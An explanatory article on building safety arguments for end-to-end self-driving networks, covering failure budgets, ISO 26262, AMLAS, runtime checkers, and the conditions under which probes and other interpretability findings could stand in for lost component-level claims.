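# Interpretability as a source of the intermediate claims missing from safety arguments for end-to-end models

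## Safety arguments and the claims they are built from

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Rules for nuclear plants, air-traffic control and medical devices call for one, and makers of self-driving vehicles have taken up the practice since the standard UL 4600 appeared in 2020. A safety case for a machine usually makes claims about its parts, such as that a car's detector finds pedestrians and its brakes stop the car. Some newer driving systems consist of one trained neural network that turns camera images into a path for the car, with no separate detector to make a claim about. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, might supply evidence for a replacement claim, such as that some internal signal tracks pedestrians. Whether such a claim can replace the original depends on the original's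 role in the argument.

A safety case starts from one claim about the whole system. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) begins its template with the claim that an automated driver is safe enough for its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to work. That claim is too broad to check against a test report, so the writers of the case split it into smaller claims, and split those again, until some evidence bears directly on each. The claims between the top claim and the evidence are called intermediate claims, and they are usually about what one part of the system does. An example is "The detector finds pedestrians in daylight", for which the evidence would be the results of a test on labelled images. A claim can also include a number, and Rushby (2024) gives the example of a probability of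 failure on demand below 1 in 10,000. The argument is the stated reasoning, at each level, for why the smaller claims together are enough to support the larger one.

Engineers mostly write safety arguments in one of two ways. In Goal Structuring Notation, defined in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the argument is a diagram with claims in rectangles ("goals"), the reasoning between them in parallelograms ("strategies") and references to evidence in circles ("solutions"). The claims-arguments-evidence form, described in Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, links claims, which are true-or-false statements, to the evidence for them, with an optional note on the reasoning, such as "argue by considering safety of subsystems".

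A clearly diagrammed safety argument can still be unsound. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from a consortium of car makers, suppliers and academics, warns that the top claim can fail even when every sub-claim holds, because the parts interact in unforeseen ways or because one organisation has made a wrong assumption about another's work. Reviewers therefore also look for defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim, or the step from evidence to claim, might be wrong.

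### The 4+1 principles

Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, boiled the software standards for aircraft, railways and cars down to four principles, plus one that cuts across the rest (hence "4+1"):

1. Safety requirements must address the ways in which the software could contribute to a hazard. On some infusion pumps the software registered a single key press as several, so that a rate of 10 mL an hour could become 100. A general demand for correct software is too vague to catch this; the requirement has to describe the failure.
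2. The intent of the requirements must survive as engineers break them down into more detailed ones.
3. The software must satisfy the requirements. A probable cause of the loss of the Mars Polar Lander was software that shut down the descent engines too early, and the tests had not covered brief false signals from the touchdown sensors well enough.
4. Engineers must find and deal with hazardous behaviour that the requirements never foresaw. On a Boeing 777 out of Perth in 2005, the software used readings from an accelerometer that had failed four years before, because a restart had wiped the record of the fault.
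5. (the "+1") Confidence must match the software's contribution to risk. The Boeing 777's primary flight computer got triple redundancy and mathematical proofs, since its failure could mean loss of control.

The principle about intent matters most for the question of components. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate it with an accident in which the software behaved exactly as specified. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. At a high level, the software was required not to deploy the spoilers and thrust reversers until the aircraft was on the ground, which was a sound requirement. In simplified form, the detailed requirements defined "on the ground" as a load of over 12 tons on each main landing gear or, for the spoilers only, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. The crew had banked the aircraft against an expected crosswind, so it came down on one gear,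 and the wheel on that side slid on the water without spinning up. Neither condition was met, and the aircraft ran off the runway into an embankment, killing two of the 70 people aboard.

To check that a detailed requirement preserves the original intent, a reviewer needs a component that the requirement applies to and an interface, which is a quantity with an agreed meaning that passes between components. The Warsaw software had both, with the load on each gear and the speed of the wheels as its interface. A reviewer could therefore ask whether "12 tons on each gear" meant "on the ground" in every landing that matters. Nobody checked this well enough before the crash, but investigators could later identify the line where the meaning was lost. A single trained network that turned all the sensor readings into spoiler commands might have failed in the same landing, and there would have been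 no written translation of "on the ground" to examine. Engineers can still divide the requirements on such a network by hazard or by weather, but each resulting requirement applies to the whole network.

Hawkins and colleagues add that the standards are weak on this point. They require that each detailed requirement trace back to a higher one, but place much less emphasis on recording why the detailed requirement captures the higher one.

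### A failure budget for pedestrians

An example with invented numbers shows what component claims do in a quantitative argument. A car may hit a pedestrian in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters, and its designers divide this allowed failure rate of 0.0001 among four parts.

| Part | Allowance per encounter (invented) | What the team has to prove | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
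| Detection | 0.00005 | It reports the pedestrian early enough and near enough to the true position | about 60,000 |
| Prediction | 0.00002 | Given a correct detection, its forecast covers the path the pedestrian takes | about 150,000 |
| Planning | 0.00002 | Given a good forecast, the chosen trajectory avoids the pedestrian | about 150,000 |
| Braking | 0.00001 | Given a command to brake, the car slows as commanded | about 300,000 |

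The four allowances add up to 0.0001, which is an upper bound on the probability that at least one requirement is broken in an encounter. This follows from the union bound: P(A or B or C or D) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D). The bound holds whether or not the failures are independent, because adding up the encounters in which each part breaks its requirement counts every encounter with a failure at least once. If heavy rain delays a detection and weakens the braking in the same encounter, that encounter is counted twice, so the sum can be higher than the true number of encounters with a failure but never lower.

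The bound covers only encounters in which at least one part violates its requirement. The argument also needs the claim that the car misses the pedestrian if all four parts meet their requirements. This claim is another form of the principle about intent, and it's easy to get wrong. For example, the detection team may promise positions accurate to within 50 cm while the planning team has assumed 20 cm.

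The last column of the table follows from the standard rule of thumb that zero failures in *n* independent trials puts the failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. By the same rule, the whole car would need only 30,000 failure-free encounters, so splitting the budget this way doesn't reduce the number of trials, but it does make them easier to run. Brakes can run on a rig all night, and a planner can run in simulation on perfect detections. A team that changes the planner also doesn't need to repeat the brake tests.

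A different split does reduce the number of trials. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) analyses a car that drives at constant speed on a straight road where stationary objects occasionally appear. Its perception system estimates the distance to the nearest object at a fixed rate, and the car brakes fully once an estimate drops below a threshold *c*. The car needs a shorter distance *b* to stop, which leaves a buffer of *c* − *b*, long enough for at least *k* estimates. A collision happens only if all of these estimates are too long. The expected number of collisions is then the expected number of objects multiplied by the probability of missing one.

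Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume the worst-case dependence between estimates when they bound the probability that all *k* fail, because an error in one frame makes the same error in the next more likely. The chance that all *k* fail cannot exceed the chance that the last one fails, so a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 per estimate gives a bound of 1 in 1,000. Treating three estimates as independent would give one in a billion.

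Their target is fewer than 1 collision per 100,000 km. If a road survey shows fewer than 1 object per 100 km, and perception tests show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, the product is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 collisions per km, which meets it. The union bound comes back in the treatment of confidence. If the survey's bound has a chance α₁ of being wrong and the perception bound a chance α₂, the conclusion has a chance of at most α₁ + α₂. (The same rule applies to the invented budget, where four teams each reporting at 95% confidence would support the total at only 80%.)

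For a stricter target of 1 collision per million km at 90% confidence, Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate that about 15,900 perception samples and 26,500 km of road survey would give each of the two tests at least an 80% chance of success, provided the true rates are half the limits. Supporting the same claim by test-driving the car would take at least 2.3 million km without a collision. The two tests need less data because they split a very rare event into two less rare ones, whose rates can be measured separately and then multiplied.

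Vaicenavicius and colleagues do not claim that their example is realistic. It assumes that objects never move and that false alarms do no harm. The method also requires the perception system to output a distance that someone can compare with the true one. They acknowledge that, for black-box systems, brute-force testing may be the only way to prepare for a rare combination of bad conditions.

### Arguing for one machine-learned component

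In that example, deriving a component-level target from a vehicle-level one takes only a few steps, but on real roads it is harder. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on perception in automated driving, examines an earlier analysis that turned "stop if a pedestrian is crossing" into "locate pedestrians to within 50 cm", and finds that the analysis had no general method for deriving the second requirement from the first.

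AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, begins after that step. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. The developers define the scope of the component's role, translate its safety requirements into machine-learning terms, justify the data, train the model, verify it on data not used in training, and check it inside the deployed system. Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it.

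The worked example is a stop sign detector. It must detect and correctly locate a sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a sign that isn't there in under 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. The second stage turns these requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which must hold across set ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. Mean average precision is a single score that combines missed, false and misplaced detections. The developers then have to show that meeting this score satisfies all three original requirements, which takes some care because a combined score can be high while one of its components is poor.

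In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied the full AMLAS method to a pedestrian emergency braking system in a simulator. AMLAS requires 34 pieces of evidence, and the safety case was large even though the operational design domain was deliberately tiny.

AMLAS starts from safety requirements already allocated to the component, and it explicitly assumes that the wider safety process has identified them correctly. It therefore can't be applied to pedestrian detection when no separate component performs that task.

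Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) provide a framework for safety work on cars. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when safety-related electrical and electronic systems malfunction, such as when a camera goes dark. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction because a system's specification or performance is inadequate, such as when a working detector misses a pedestrian in a dark coat. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both to AI in vehicles and applies wherever engineers can allocate safety requirements to the AI.

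### Terms for driving models and their insides

A modular system consists of separate parts with defined interfaces, and engineers can specify and test each part alone. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes a small one in which a trained detector passes pedestrian classifications and confidence levels to a conventional controller, which brakes if a pedestrian is within a set distance. Larger systems also have a planner, which chooses the trajectory. An end-to-end model is one trained network that maps sensor data to a driving plan or control command, for instance camera images to the car's path over the next few seconds. In such a model, "planner" means the last stage, which produces the trajectory. The broader term "monolithic model" covers any model, for driving or not, whose internal stages have no specified interfaces. Engineers can test a driving system open-loop, by comparing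 its plans with recorded driving, or closed-loop, by letting its plans move the vehicle, which changes what its sensors detect next.

Activations are the numbers a network computes at an internal layer for a given input. A camera frame with a child at the kerb might produce several thousand of them at one layer, none of them labelled. An auxiliary output is an extra prediction that developers train the model to make alongside its main output. For example, a model that plans a path might also predict boxes around pedestrians. A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train to read a specified property from the activations, such as whether a pedestrian is within 30 metres.

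A researcher using a probe chooses the property in advance, but one using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) labels features after the SAE has learned them. An SAE is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent one property of the input or the plan. For example, a researcher might look through the frames that activate a feature, find that almost all of them show someone waiting at a crossing, and label the feature accordingly.

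An intervention is a change to an activation or feature, made to see whether the output changes. A researcher could set the "waiting at a crossing" feature to zero on a frame where the model plans to brake. If the new plan is to drive on, the braking depended on that feature in that frame. If the model still plans to brake, the feature's label may be wrong, or information about the pedestrian may reach the plan by another route.

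## What end-to-end driving removes from the argument, and what remains

Suppose the designers of the car with the pedestrian budget keep its brakes but replace its detection, prediction and planning parts with one trained network that turns camera images into a trajectory.

The detection claim was that the detector reports the pedestrian early enough and close enough to the true position. The end-to-end network doesn't report pedestrians, so a test team has nothing to compare with a labelled position. The team can watch what the car does, but learns less from that. If the car passes a woman at the kerb without slowing, the network may have detected her and treated her as likely to stay there, or it may have missed her. A detector's log would show which, and the team would count a miss as a failure even though she never stepped out. With only the trajectory, the team finds out about a miss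 when a pedestrian steps into the road.

The claims for prediction and planning each assumed correct input from the previous component. Engineers test such claims by feeding correct detections into the prediction component or correct forecasts into the planning component. The end-to-end network accepts neither as input, so they cannot run these tests on it. Only the braking claim remains unchanged.

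The three lost allowances add up to 0.00009, and the designers can give the whole sum to the network. Its trajectory may lead to a collision in at most 9 of 100,000 encounters. By the 3/*n* rule, about 33,000 failure-free encounters would support this with 95% confidence, which is fewer than any of the three replaced parts needed alone. But every trial now runs from raw images to a finished trajectory and needs a real or convincingly simulated pedestrian. After any retraining, the count restarts at zero unless the team can show that the change did not affect how the network handles pedestrians. The designers no longer risk a mismatch in which the detection team promises 50 cm and the planning team assumes 20 cm, because neither figure exists any more.

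### The range of designs

Most of the debate about driving architectures concerns systems between these two cars. GM's *Compound AI* (2026) lists modular pipelines, pure end-to-end learning and a "structured middle path" as options. For a safety argument, the middle path covers two different designs, depending on whether the later stages receive the readable quantities.

| Design | What passes between stages | What engineers can specify and test | What stays out of reach |
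|---|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | Objects, positions and forecasts in agreed units | Each module alone, against its own requirement | A guarantee that the module requirements are enough together |
| Modules trained jointly | Often the same quantities, plus learned numbers with no agreed meaning | The readable quantities, against labels | The planner's behaviour given the readable quantities alone, if it also uses the learned numbers |
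| One network with auxiliary outputs | Learned numbers only; a map or boxes come out at the side | The accuracy of the side outputs | Whether the trajectory depends on what the side outputs show |
| One network without them | Learned numbers only | The trajectory or control command | Everything before it |

In joint training, backpropagation uses the error in the final trajectory to adjust both the planner and the perception stages that feed it. The perception stages therefore learn to pass on whatever helps the planner, which may differ from what a person would have specified for the interface.

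Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system of this type. Its components exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers that acquire their meaning in training, and training corrections pass through the whole model. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and a graph of the road, which Waymo uses to validate the car's decisions, run simulations and grade the driving. A test team can check those objects against labels much as it would check a detector. But the later stages also receive the embeddings, so an accurate list of objects doesn't show what the trajectory was based on.

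Wayve, a British developer, is closer to the single network. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes Wayve's AV2.0 system as one neural network that performs all driving tasks. Shirouzu reports in a news story that Wayve's engine produces a "safety map" of the unfolding traffic and identifies safe paths. If the map is a side output of the network, AV2.0 belongs in the third row of the table, and the map's value to a safety case depends on how closely the trajectory follows it.

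### The conflict with ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the safety standard for malfunctioning electronics in cars, follows the V model. Engineers refine requirements down the left arm of the V, from the vehicle to the software architecture to individual units, then test back up the right arm. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines how machine learning affects this process.

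Salay and colleagues found that even a single learned module breaks the standard's assumption that each unit has a complete specification. A learned unit has a training set instead, which can never be complete. They doubted that anyone could fully specify "pedestrian", but a partial specification is possible. For example, if a pedestrian must be under nine feet tall, engineers can use that to filter out false detections. The 2011 edition of the standard listed 34 software techniques at the unit level. About 40% of them, such as the rule against using one variable name for several things, did not apply to a learned component. The others applied directly or after some adaptation. Salay and colleagues were therefore willing to relax the standard for learned components, with redundancy around them where the risk was high.

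They were much less willing to do so for end-to-end driving. Their example was a 2016 network that produced steering commands straight from raw sensor data, with no stage for lane detection or path planning. They wrote that the unit level "no longer exists" in such a system. They thought that extracting units from the trained network and interpreting them wouldn't help, because the extracted structure emerges in training and can change arbitrarily when engineers retrain on slightly different data. They recommended that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only at the component level.

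This point about instability matters more for interpretability than the rest of the paper does. If it is right, a claim based on the internals of one version of a network would no longer be valid after the next software update. Salay and colleagues inferred the instability from a general property of training, which can produce networks that behave alike but differ in structure. They ran no experiment on a driving network. Researchers can measure how much structure survives retraining, and a safety case that relied on internal findings would need that measurement.

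Standards have since begun to cover machine learning, mostly following the distinction that Salay and colleagues drew. A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted each requirement in the software part of ISO 26262 to components trained by supervised learning. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) sets out a safety lifecycle for AI in vehicles, which includes defining the boundaries and interfaces of AI components. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers automated driving systems as a whole and, according to Chen and colleagues, also treats AI algorithms as software components.

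A developer can declare the whole driving network to be one such component. The safety requirement on that component is then roughly "drive safely", and there are no smaller components to which more specific requirements could be assigned. Chen and colleagues, who include a safety engineer at Wayve, concede that developers of end-to-end systems can't easily base their safety case on standards alone, because validated standards for this technology are lacking.

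### Component claims had gaps already

All of this makes the modular car look better than it is. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi (2026) list gaps under each of the principles of safety assurance for machine-learned functions. One is the semantic gap, the difference between what people mean by safe behaviour and what a specification expresses. Another is that engineers can't trace the criteria for acceptable risk down to the metrics they use to judge a trained model.

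The first line of the pedestrian budget has this second gap. It allows the detector 5 failures in 100,000 encounters, but detectors are scored per image, for example by a mean average precision of 0.90. To convert that score into a failure rate per encounter, the team would need to know how misses cluster in successive frames of the same encounter, and whether the detector misses distant adults or children stepping out between parked cars. Two detectors with the same score can differ greatly in both respects. The budget's arithmetic is sound, but the failure rate in its first line may be little better than a guess.

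Hand-made interfaces also cause errors. *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) reviews ways of containing errors that propagate from one decoupled module to the next. For example, a detector might assign a half-hidden cyclist a confidence of 40%, below a hand-set threshold of 50%. The detector then leaves the cyclist off its list, and the planner continues as if the cyclist were not there. In a jointly trained system, the weak signal can reach the planner, which may learn to slow down a little in response. An interface that describes a pedestrian only by a box and a speed also leaves out much that a driver would use, such as whether the pedestrian is looking at a phone.

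These are good reasons to think that an end-to-end car might drive better and that a modular safety case is often weaker than its diagram suggests, but they don't provide a safety case for the end-to-end car. If a reviewer of a modular system objects that a detection score is weak evidence about encounters, the team can measure how misses cluster, because it can count them. A network that outputs only trajectories has no detection score for the reviewer to object to.

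### Where developers stand

Waymo prefers a few large models to the early industry practice of using one module for pedestrians, another for tracking cars and another for traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that practice "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. The company also rejects networks that turn raw pixels directly into steering commands, which it says risk "black box failures", and it calls the separate layer that checks its own driving model's plans non-negotiable. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Srikanth Thirumalai, the vice president in charge of Waymo's onboard software, as saying "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". He argued that a car, unlike a chatbot user, can't ask again.

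Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, keeps more of the old division. Its *Compound AI* (2025) breaks the task into sensing, planning and acting, each with one or more dedicated models, and combines these with end-to-end learning. Mobileye's slides from 2024 give one reason for this. Most human drivers roll through stop signs, so correct stops are rare in recorded driving, and a network that imitates the recordings will tend to learn the wrong behaviour. Developers must then filter or reweight the data, which Mobileye complains merely moves the hand-written "glue code" from the car to the data centre. In January 2026 the company announced a further layer for slow, contextual reasoning. *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Schwiger, 2026) reports that this layer is kept separate from the fast, safety-critical decisions.

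By contrast, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, founded the company on the conviction that one large network would outperform modular, hand-coded systems, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an investor's summary of an interview with him. As proof, the summary cites Wayve's driving in hundreds of cities without high-definition maps. A 2026 funding announcement from Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, another investor, mentions a "safety-by-design architecture" and robotaxi trials with Uber starting that year.

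Each company argues for the design it sells. Wayve's evidence is about how widely its system can drive, not how rarely it fails. Waymo reports more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but that record is for the whole system, including the maps, the lidar and the validation layer, so it doesn't show which of these design choices are responsible.

### Miles and scenarios

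A safety case for any of these cars can leave the inside alone and argue from behaviour. The simplest such argument counts miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked out how many it would take. If *R* is the probability of getting through a mile without a failure, then *n* failure-free miles demonstrate that reliability with confidence *C*:

C = 1 − Rⁿ, and therefore n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

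American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause deaths at no higher a rate would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. If deaths do occur, Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Injuries and ordinary crashes are common enough that a few million miles can be sufficient.

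When "Driving to Safety" was published, Google's fleet had covered 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, has now covered more than 200 million without a driver, so the paper's requirement of 275 million miles no longer looks absurd. Even if none of Waymo's miles had included a fatal crash, they would only bound the rate at about 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit still above the rate for human drivers.

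More seriously, the formula treats all the miles as trials of one unchanging system. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) spells out the assumption that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Waymo describes a cycle of driving, retraining and release, so earlier software drove most of the first hundred million miles. Those miles count as evidence for the current version only if someone can argue that the changes did not make the car less safe. In a modular car, that argument can be limited to the part that changed, since a new planner leaves the brake tests valid, but retraining a single end-to-end network may alter any part of its behaviour.

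Another message in the same thread, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepts that the assumption is normally false but defends the calculation as a check on overconfidence, because a claim that the miles can't support even under ideal conditions is certainly too strong. It also suggests using the miles differently, by asking how much they add to what one could already claim before driving them.

As an invented example, suppose the evidence before road testing makes it 90% likely that a car causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles and 10% likely that it causes 5. The chance of driving 50 million miles without a death is 78% at the lower rate and 8% at the higher. If the car drives that far without one, Bayes' rule reduces the probability of the higher rate from 10% to about 1.2%. If the earlier evidence had made the two rates equally likely, that probability would still be nearly 10% after the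 same miles. Good prior evidence can therefore replace many miles of testing. In a modular car, much of that evidence would come from component tests. Findings about the inside of an end-to-end network could serve the same purpose if they were sound.

Scenario tests are another source of claims about how the car behaves in specific situations, for instance that it avoids a collision when a vehicle cuts across three lanes in front of it. Engineers can run such a test thousands of times with small variations. Waymo insists on closed-loop simulation, because in a replay of recorded traffic the other cars don't react to the tested car. An argument from scenarios also needs the claim that the scenarios cover what the car will meet on the road, and that claim is no easier to establish for an end-to-end system than for a modular one.

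Testing an end-to-end car requires a more capable simulator. A separate planner can run on a list of objects and speeds, but a network that takes in images needs the simulator to generate them. Waymo does this with models that turn a compact description of the scene into synthetic camera and lidar data, with text prompts for the weather and time of day. The safety case then needs the additional claim that the network reacts to synthetic images as it would to real ones.

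Simulation can recover a little of the lost detection claim. A team can run the same scene with and without a pedestrian and compare the two trajectories. If they differ, the network must have picked up something about the pedestrian. If they don't, the result is ambiguous whenever a careful driver would have done the same in both scenes, as with the woman who stays at the kerb.

### Splitting the argument by lifecycle

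When a safety argument can't be broken down by the car's parts, it can still be broken down by the work of making the car. Chen and colleagues do this for Wayve's AV2.0, using Assurance 2.0, a version of the claims-arguments-evidence form that explicitly includes defeaters. They replace their top claim, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with the claim that it meets all its requirements, and add a side claim that those requirements are complete and correct.

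The argument then splits into three phases: requirements, verification and validation, and the time after deployment. These divide into 15 stages, such as test planning or incident handling. Each stage divides again under 5M1E, a scheme from factory quality control, into people ("man"), machines, methods, materials and environment, with measurement as a check on the other five. A complete case would have at least 150 sub-cases, and Chen and colleagues built spreadsheets to track them.

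Every claim in this structure has an object, whatever the architecture of the car. Its weakness shows in the three sub-cases that Chen and colleagues publish:

- For the materials of the requirements phase, the evidence is documents, such as a traceability matrix and change logs, with reviews and audits of them and a quality score for the dataset.
- For the people who do the testing, it is their CVs, plus a report confirming that each person is suitably qualified and experienced.
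- For the methods used after deployment, it is written procedures and audits of those procedures against standards.

The published claims include no driving results, so they could all be true of a car that fails to detect pedestrians in dark coats. Test results would belong with the verification-phase materials, which Chen and colleagues don't show.

The dataset score comes closest to the product itself. It uses the OASISS method, which grades training and test data against the operational design domain. Innovate UK Business Connect describes the method as applicable to both separate AI components and fully end-to-end systems. A claim such as "the training data contain enough pedestrians at night in rain" is specific and checkable, but it concerns what the network could have learned, and other evidence is needed to show what it did learn. Chen and colleagues judge their present measures,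 which are mostly qualitative, insufficient for complex evidence.

### Checkers and second driving stacks

The remaining option is to put a component with a specification back into the car. A checker compares each trajectory the network proposes with the positions and likely movements of nearby objects, and rejects it if it would cause a collision or break a set limit. The car then switches to a safer action, such as a controlled stop. Salay and colleagues recommended such a "safety envelope" for learned components in 2017. Waymo runs a validation layer that checks every trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws.

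A checker restores the planning claim in the pedestrian budget in a negative form: the car never carries out a trajectory that would hit a pedestrian in the checker's input. This claim rests on a written rule and an interface defined in metres and seconds. Engineers can test the checker on its own by feeding it thousands of bad trajectories, and the tests remain valid after the network is retrained, as long as the checker is unchanged.

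The words "knows about" bring back the detection claim, now as a claim about the checker, which must find the pedestrian itself or get the information from somewhere else. This is easier than the original task in some respects, since the checker can reject a trajectory through a pedestrian or a cyclist without telling which it is. The checker also needs a forecast, because a trajectory that is clear now may not be clear in two seconds. So two of the three lost claims, those about detection and forecasting, can be made again about the checker, but the team still has to prove both.

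How much the checker contributes depends on whether it fails in the same encounters as the network. Say the network proposes a collision in 1 of 1,000 encounters and the checker lets 1 in 100 of those through. The car then collides in 1 of 100,000 encounters, within the allowance of 9. Suppose instead that half of the network's failures involve pedestrians whom the checker also fails to detect. The collision rate rises to about 50 in 100,000, more than five times the allowance. The invented bad trajectories wouldn't reveal this, since they test the checker's geometry. To find the failures they share, the team needs scenes in which the network really failed, and only one in 1,000 encounters provides one.

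Waymo describes its validation layer as independent and separate, but in its 2025 account, the foundation model that generates the trajectories also produces the objects used for validation and "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer depends on these, it may miss the same pedestrians the model misses. The layer is also AI-based, and Waymo mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques. Checkers are traditionally trusted because they are simple enough to verify completely, so confidence in a learned checker needs a different basis.

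A second complete driving stack provides more independence. Gasgoo's *C Talk* interview with Mobileye describes end-to-end learning as one of several parallel subsystems, which count as redundant only if they use different algorithms as well as different sensors. Two stacks will sometimes disagree, so the car needs a rule for choosing between their plans. The safety argument then needs a further claim that the car picks a safe plan whenever at least one of the two is safe.

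Checkers also have to avoid false alarms, because a car that brakes hard on a motorway for a plastic bag creates a hazard. And a trajectory can pass every physical test and still be a bad idea. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead, with enough free space in the lanes to drive past it. The reason to turn around is that the vehicle is on fire, and Waymo leaves that judgement to a language-and-vision model that is part of the driving system the checker checks.

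## What a finding inside a model must show to support a claim

Suppose researchers train a probe on the activations of the end-to-end network, and it reports pedestrians well. The safety team would like to write "the model has registered the pedestrian" where the modular car had its detection claim. The new claim can do the old one's work only if six conditions hold:

1. Meaning: the signal tracks pedestrians, and not something that usually accompanies them, such as a zebra crossing.
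2. Use: the planner's trajectory depends on the signal.
3. Range: the signal keeps its meaning and its use throughout the operational design domain, for instance in rain and at dusk.
4. Error rate: the team knows how often the signal is wrong, in the unit and to the precision that the argument needs.
5. Updates: the evidence still applies after engineers retrain or modify the network.
6. Completeness: together with the other claims in the argument, this one covers the ways in which the car could hit a pedestrian.

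### Meaning and use

Philosophers have asked a similar question about when an internal state of a model represents something. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out Harding's criteria, two of which match the first two conditions: the activations must carry information about the property, and the system must use that information for its task. Harding also requires that the state be able to misrepresent the property, which that paper treats as unnecessary. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) keeps this requirement because a misrepresentation inside a network can help explain a wrong output.

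A safety case needs a standard for when a feature is wrong. If a "pedestrian" feature fires on a lamp post, the team has to count that as an error. If the team instead relabelled the feature "pedestrian or lamp post", and did the same after every other error, the feature would never be wrong and a claim about its accuracy would be worthless.

A medical experiment shows that a model's activations can contain information that the model often fails to use in its answers. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave a language model 400 patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard. The model's answers flagged only 65 of the 144, but a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, which is the chance that a random hazardous case scores higher than a random harmless one.

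What the probe detects is less certain than this number suggests. A physician wrote 200 of the 400 cases, and 132 of those were hazards. The other 200 were real patient messages, and only 12 of those were hazards. A probe that only distinguished the physician's writing from real messages would therefore reach an AUROC of about 83%. Controls used when training a probe can expose such shortcuts.

Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the missed hazards by intervening on the activations. Adding a direction computed from the model's own hits and misses, at high strength, corrected 19 of 79 misses but made 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. Setting 20 hazard-related SAE features to their typical levels in correct answers corrected none of the misses. This result is only slight evidence that the model doesn't use those features, because setting random features also changed nothing, and the intervention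 may have been too weak.

A team can sometimes show that a model isn't using an internal signal without examining the network's internals. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took real camera frames with a pedestrian near the car's path, erased the pedestrian, and compared the plans that six driving models made with and without the edit. In 787 cases, the plan for the edited frame came within a metre of where the pedestrian went, so seeing the pedestrian should have changed the plan. The plan for the original frame differed by at least half a metre and left at least half a metre more clearance in only 15 of those cases (1.9%). If a plan stays the same when the pedestrian is erased, no internal pedestrian signal was affecting it in that scene, even if a probe could read one accurately.

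The 1.9% is not the rate at which these models would yield on the road. The test was open-loop and covered 2.5 seconds, so it did not count a model that would have braked later as yielding. In 734 of the 787 cases, the team had also set the speed input to 4 or 8 metres per second, mostly on frames from a car standing still, so the models may have received contradictory inputs.

Confirming that a model uses an internal signal requires intervening on that signal. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) did so in models that receive the positions of other vehicles rather than images. When they replaced a wrong internal prediction of a neighbouring vehicle's movement with the right one, the model's plan shifted towards a safer path. They read that plan from the activations with a second probe, so the result doesn't show that the driving itself would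 change. They also found that in near-collisions the models often formed the relevant prediction too late. The pedestrian claim must therefore specify that the model has registered the pedestrian while the car can still stop.

### Range, error rate and updates

Evidence from one setting often transfers only partly to another. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's language models performed poorly on long texts and multi-turn conversations. Yang and colleagues used 88 frames from Boston to predict how five driving models would behave on 148 frames from Singapore, where traffic keeps left. The ranking of the models by how far they planned to drive carried over well, but only 60% of the individual measurements stayed within their Boston confidence intervals. The ranking could help a buyer choose between models, but a safety argument relies on the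 measurements themselves, which a team would have to repeat in Singapore.

Darkening a frame to resemble night moved every model's plan further than erasing the pedestrian did, so a test of use in daylight is poor support for a claim about driving at night.

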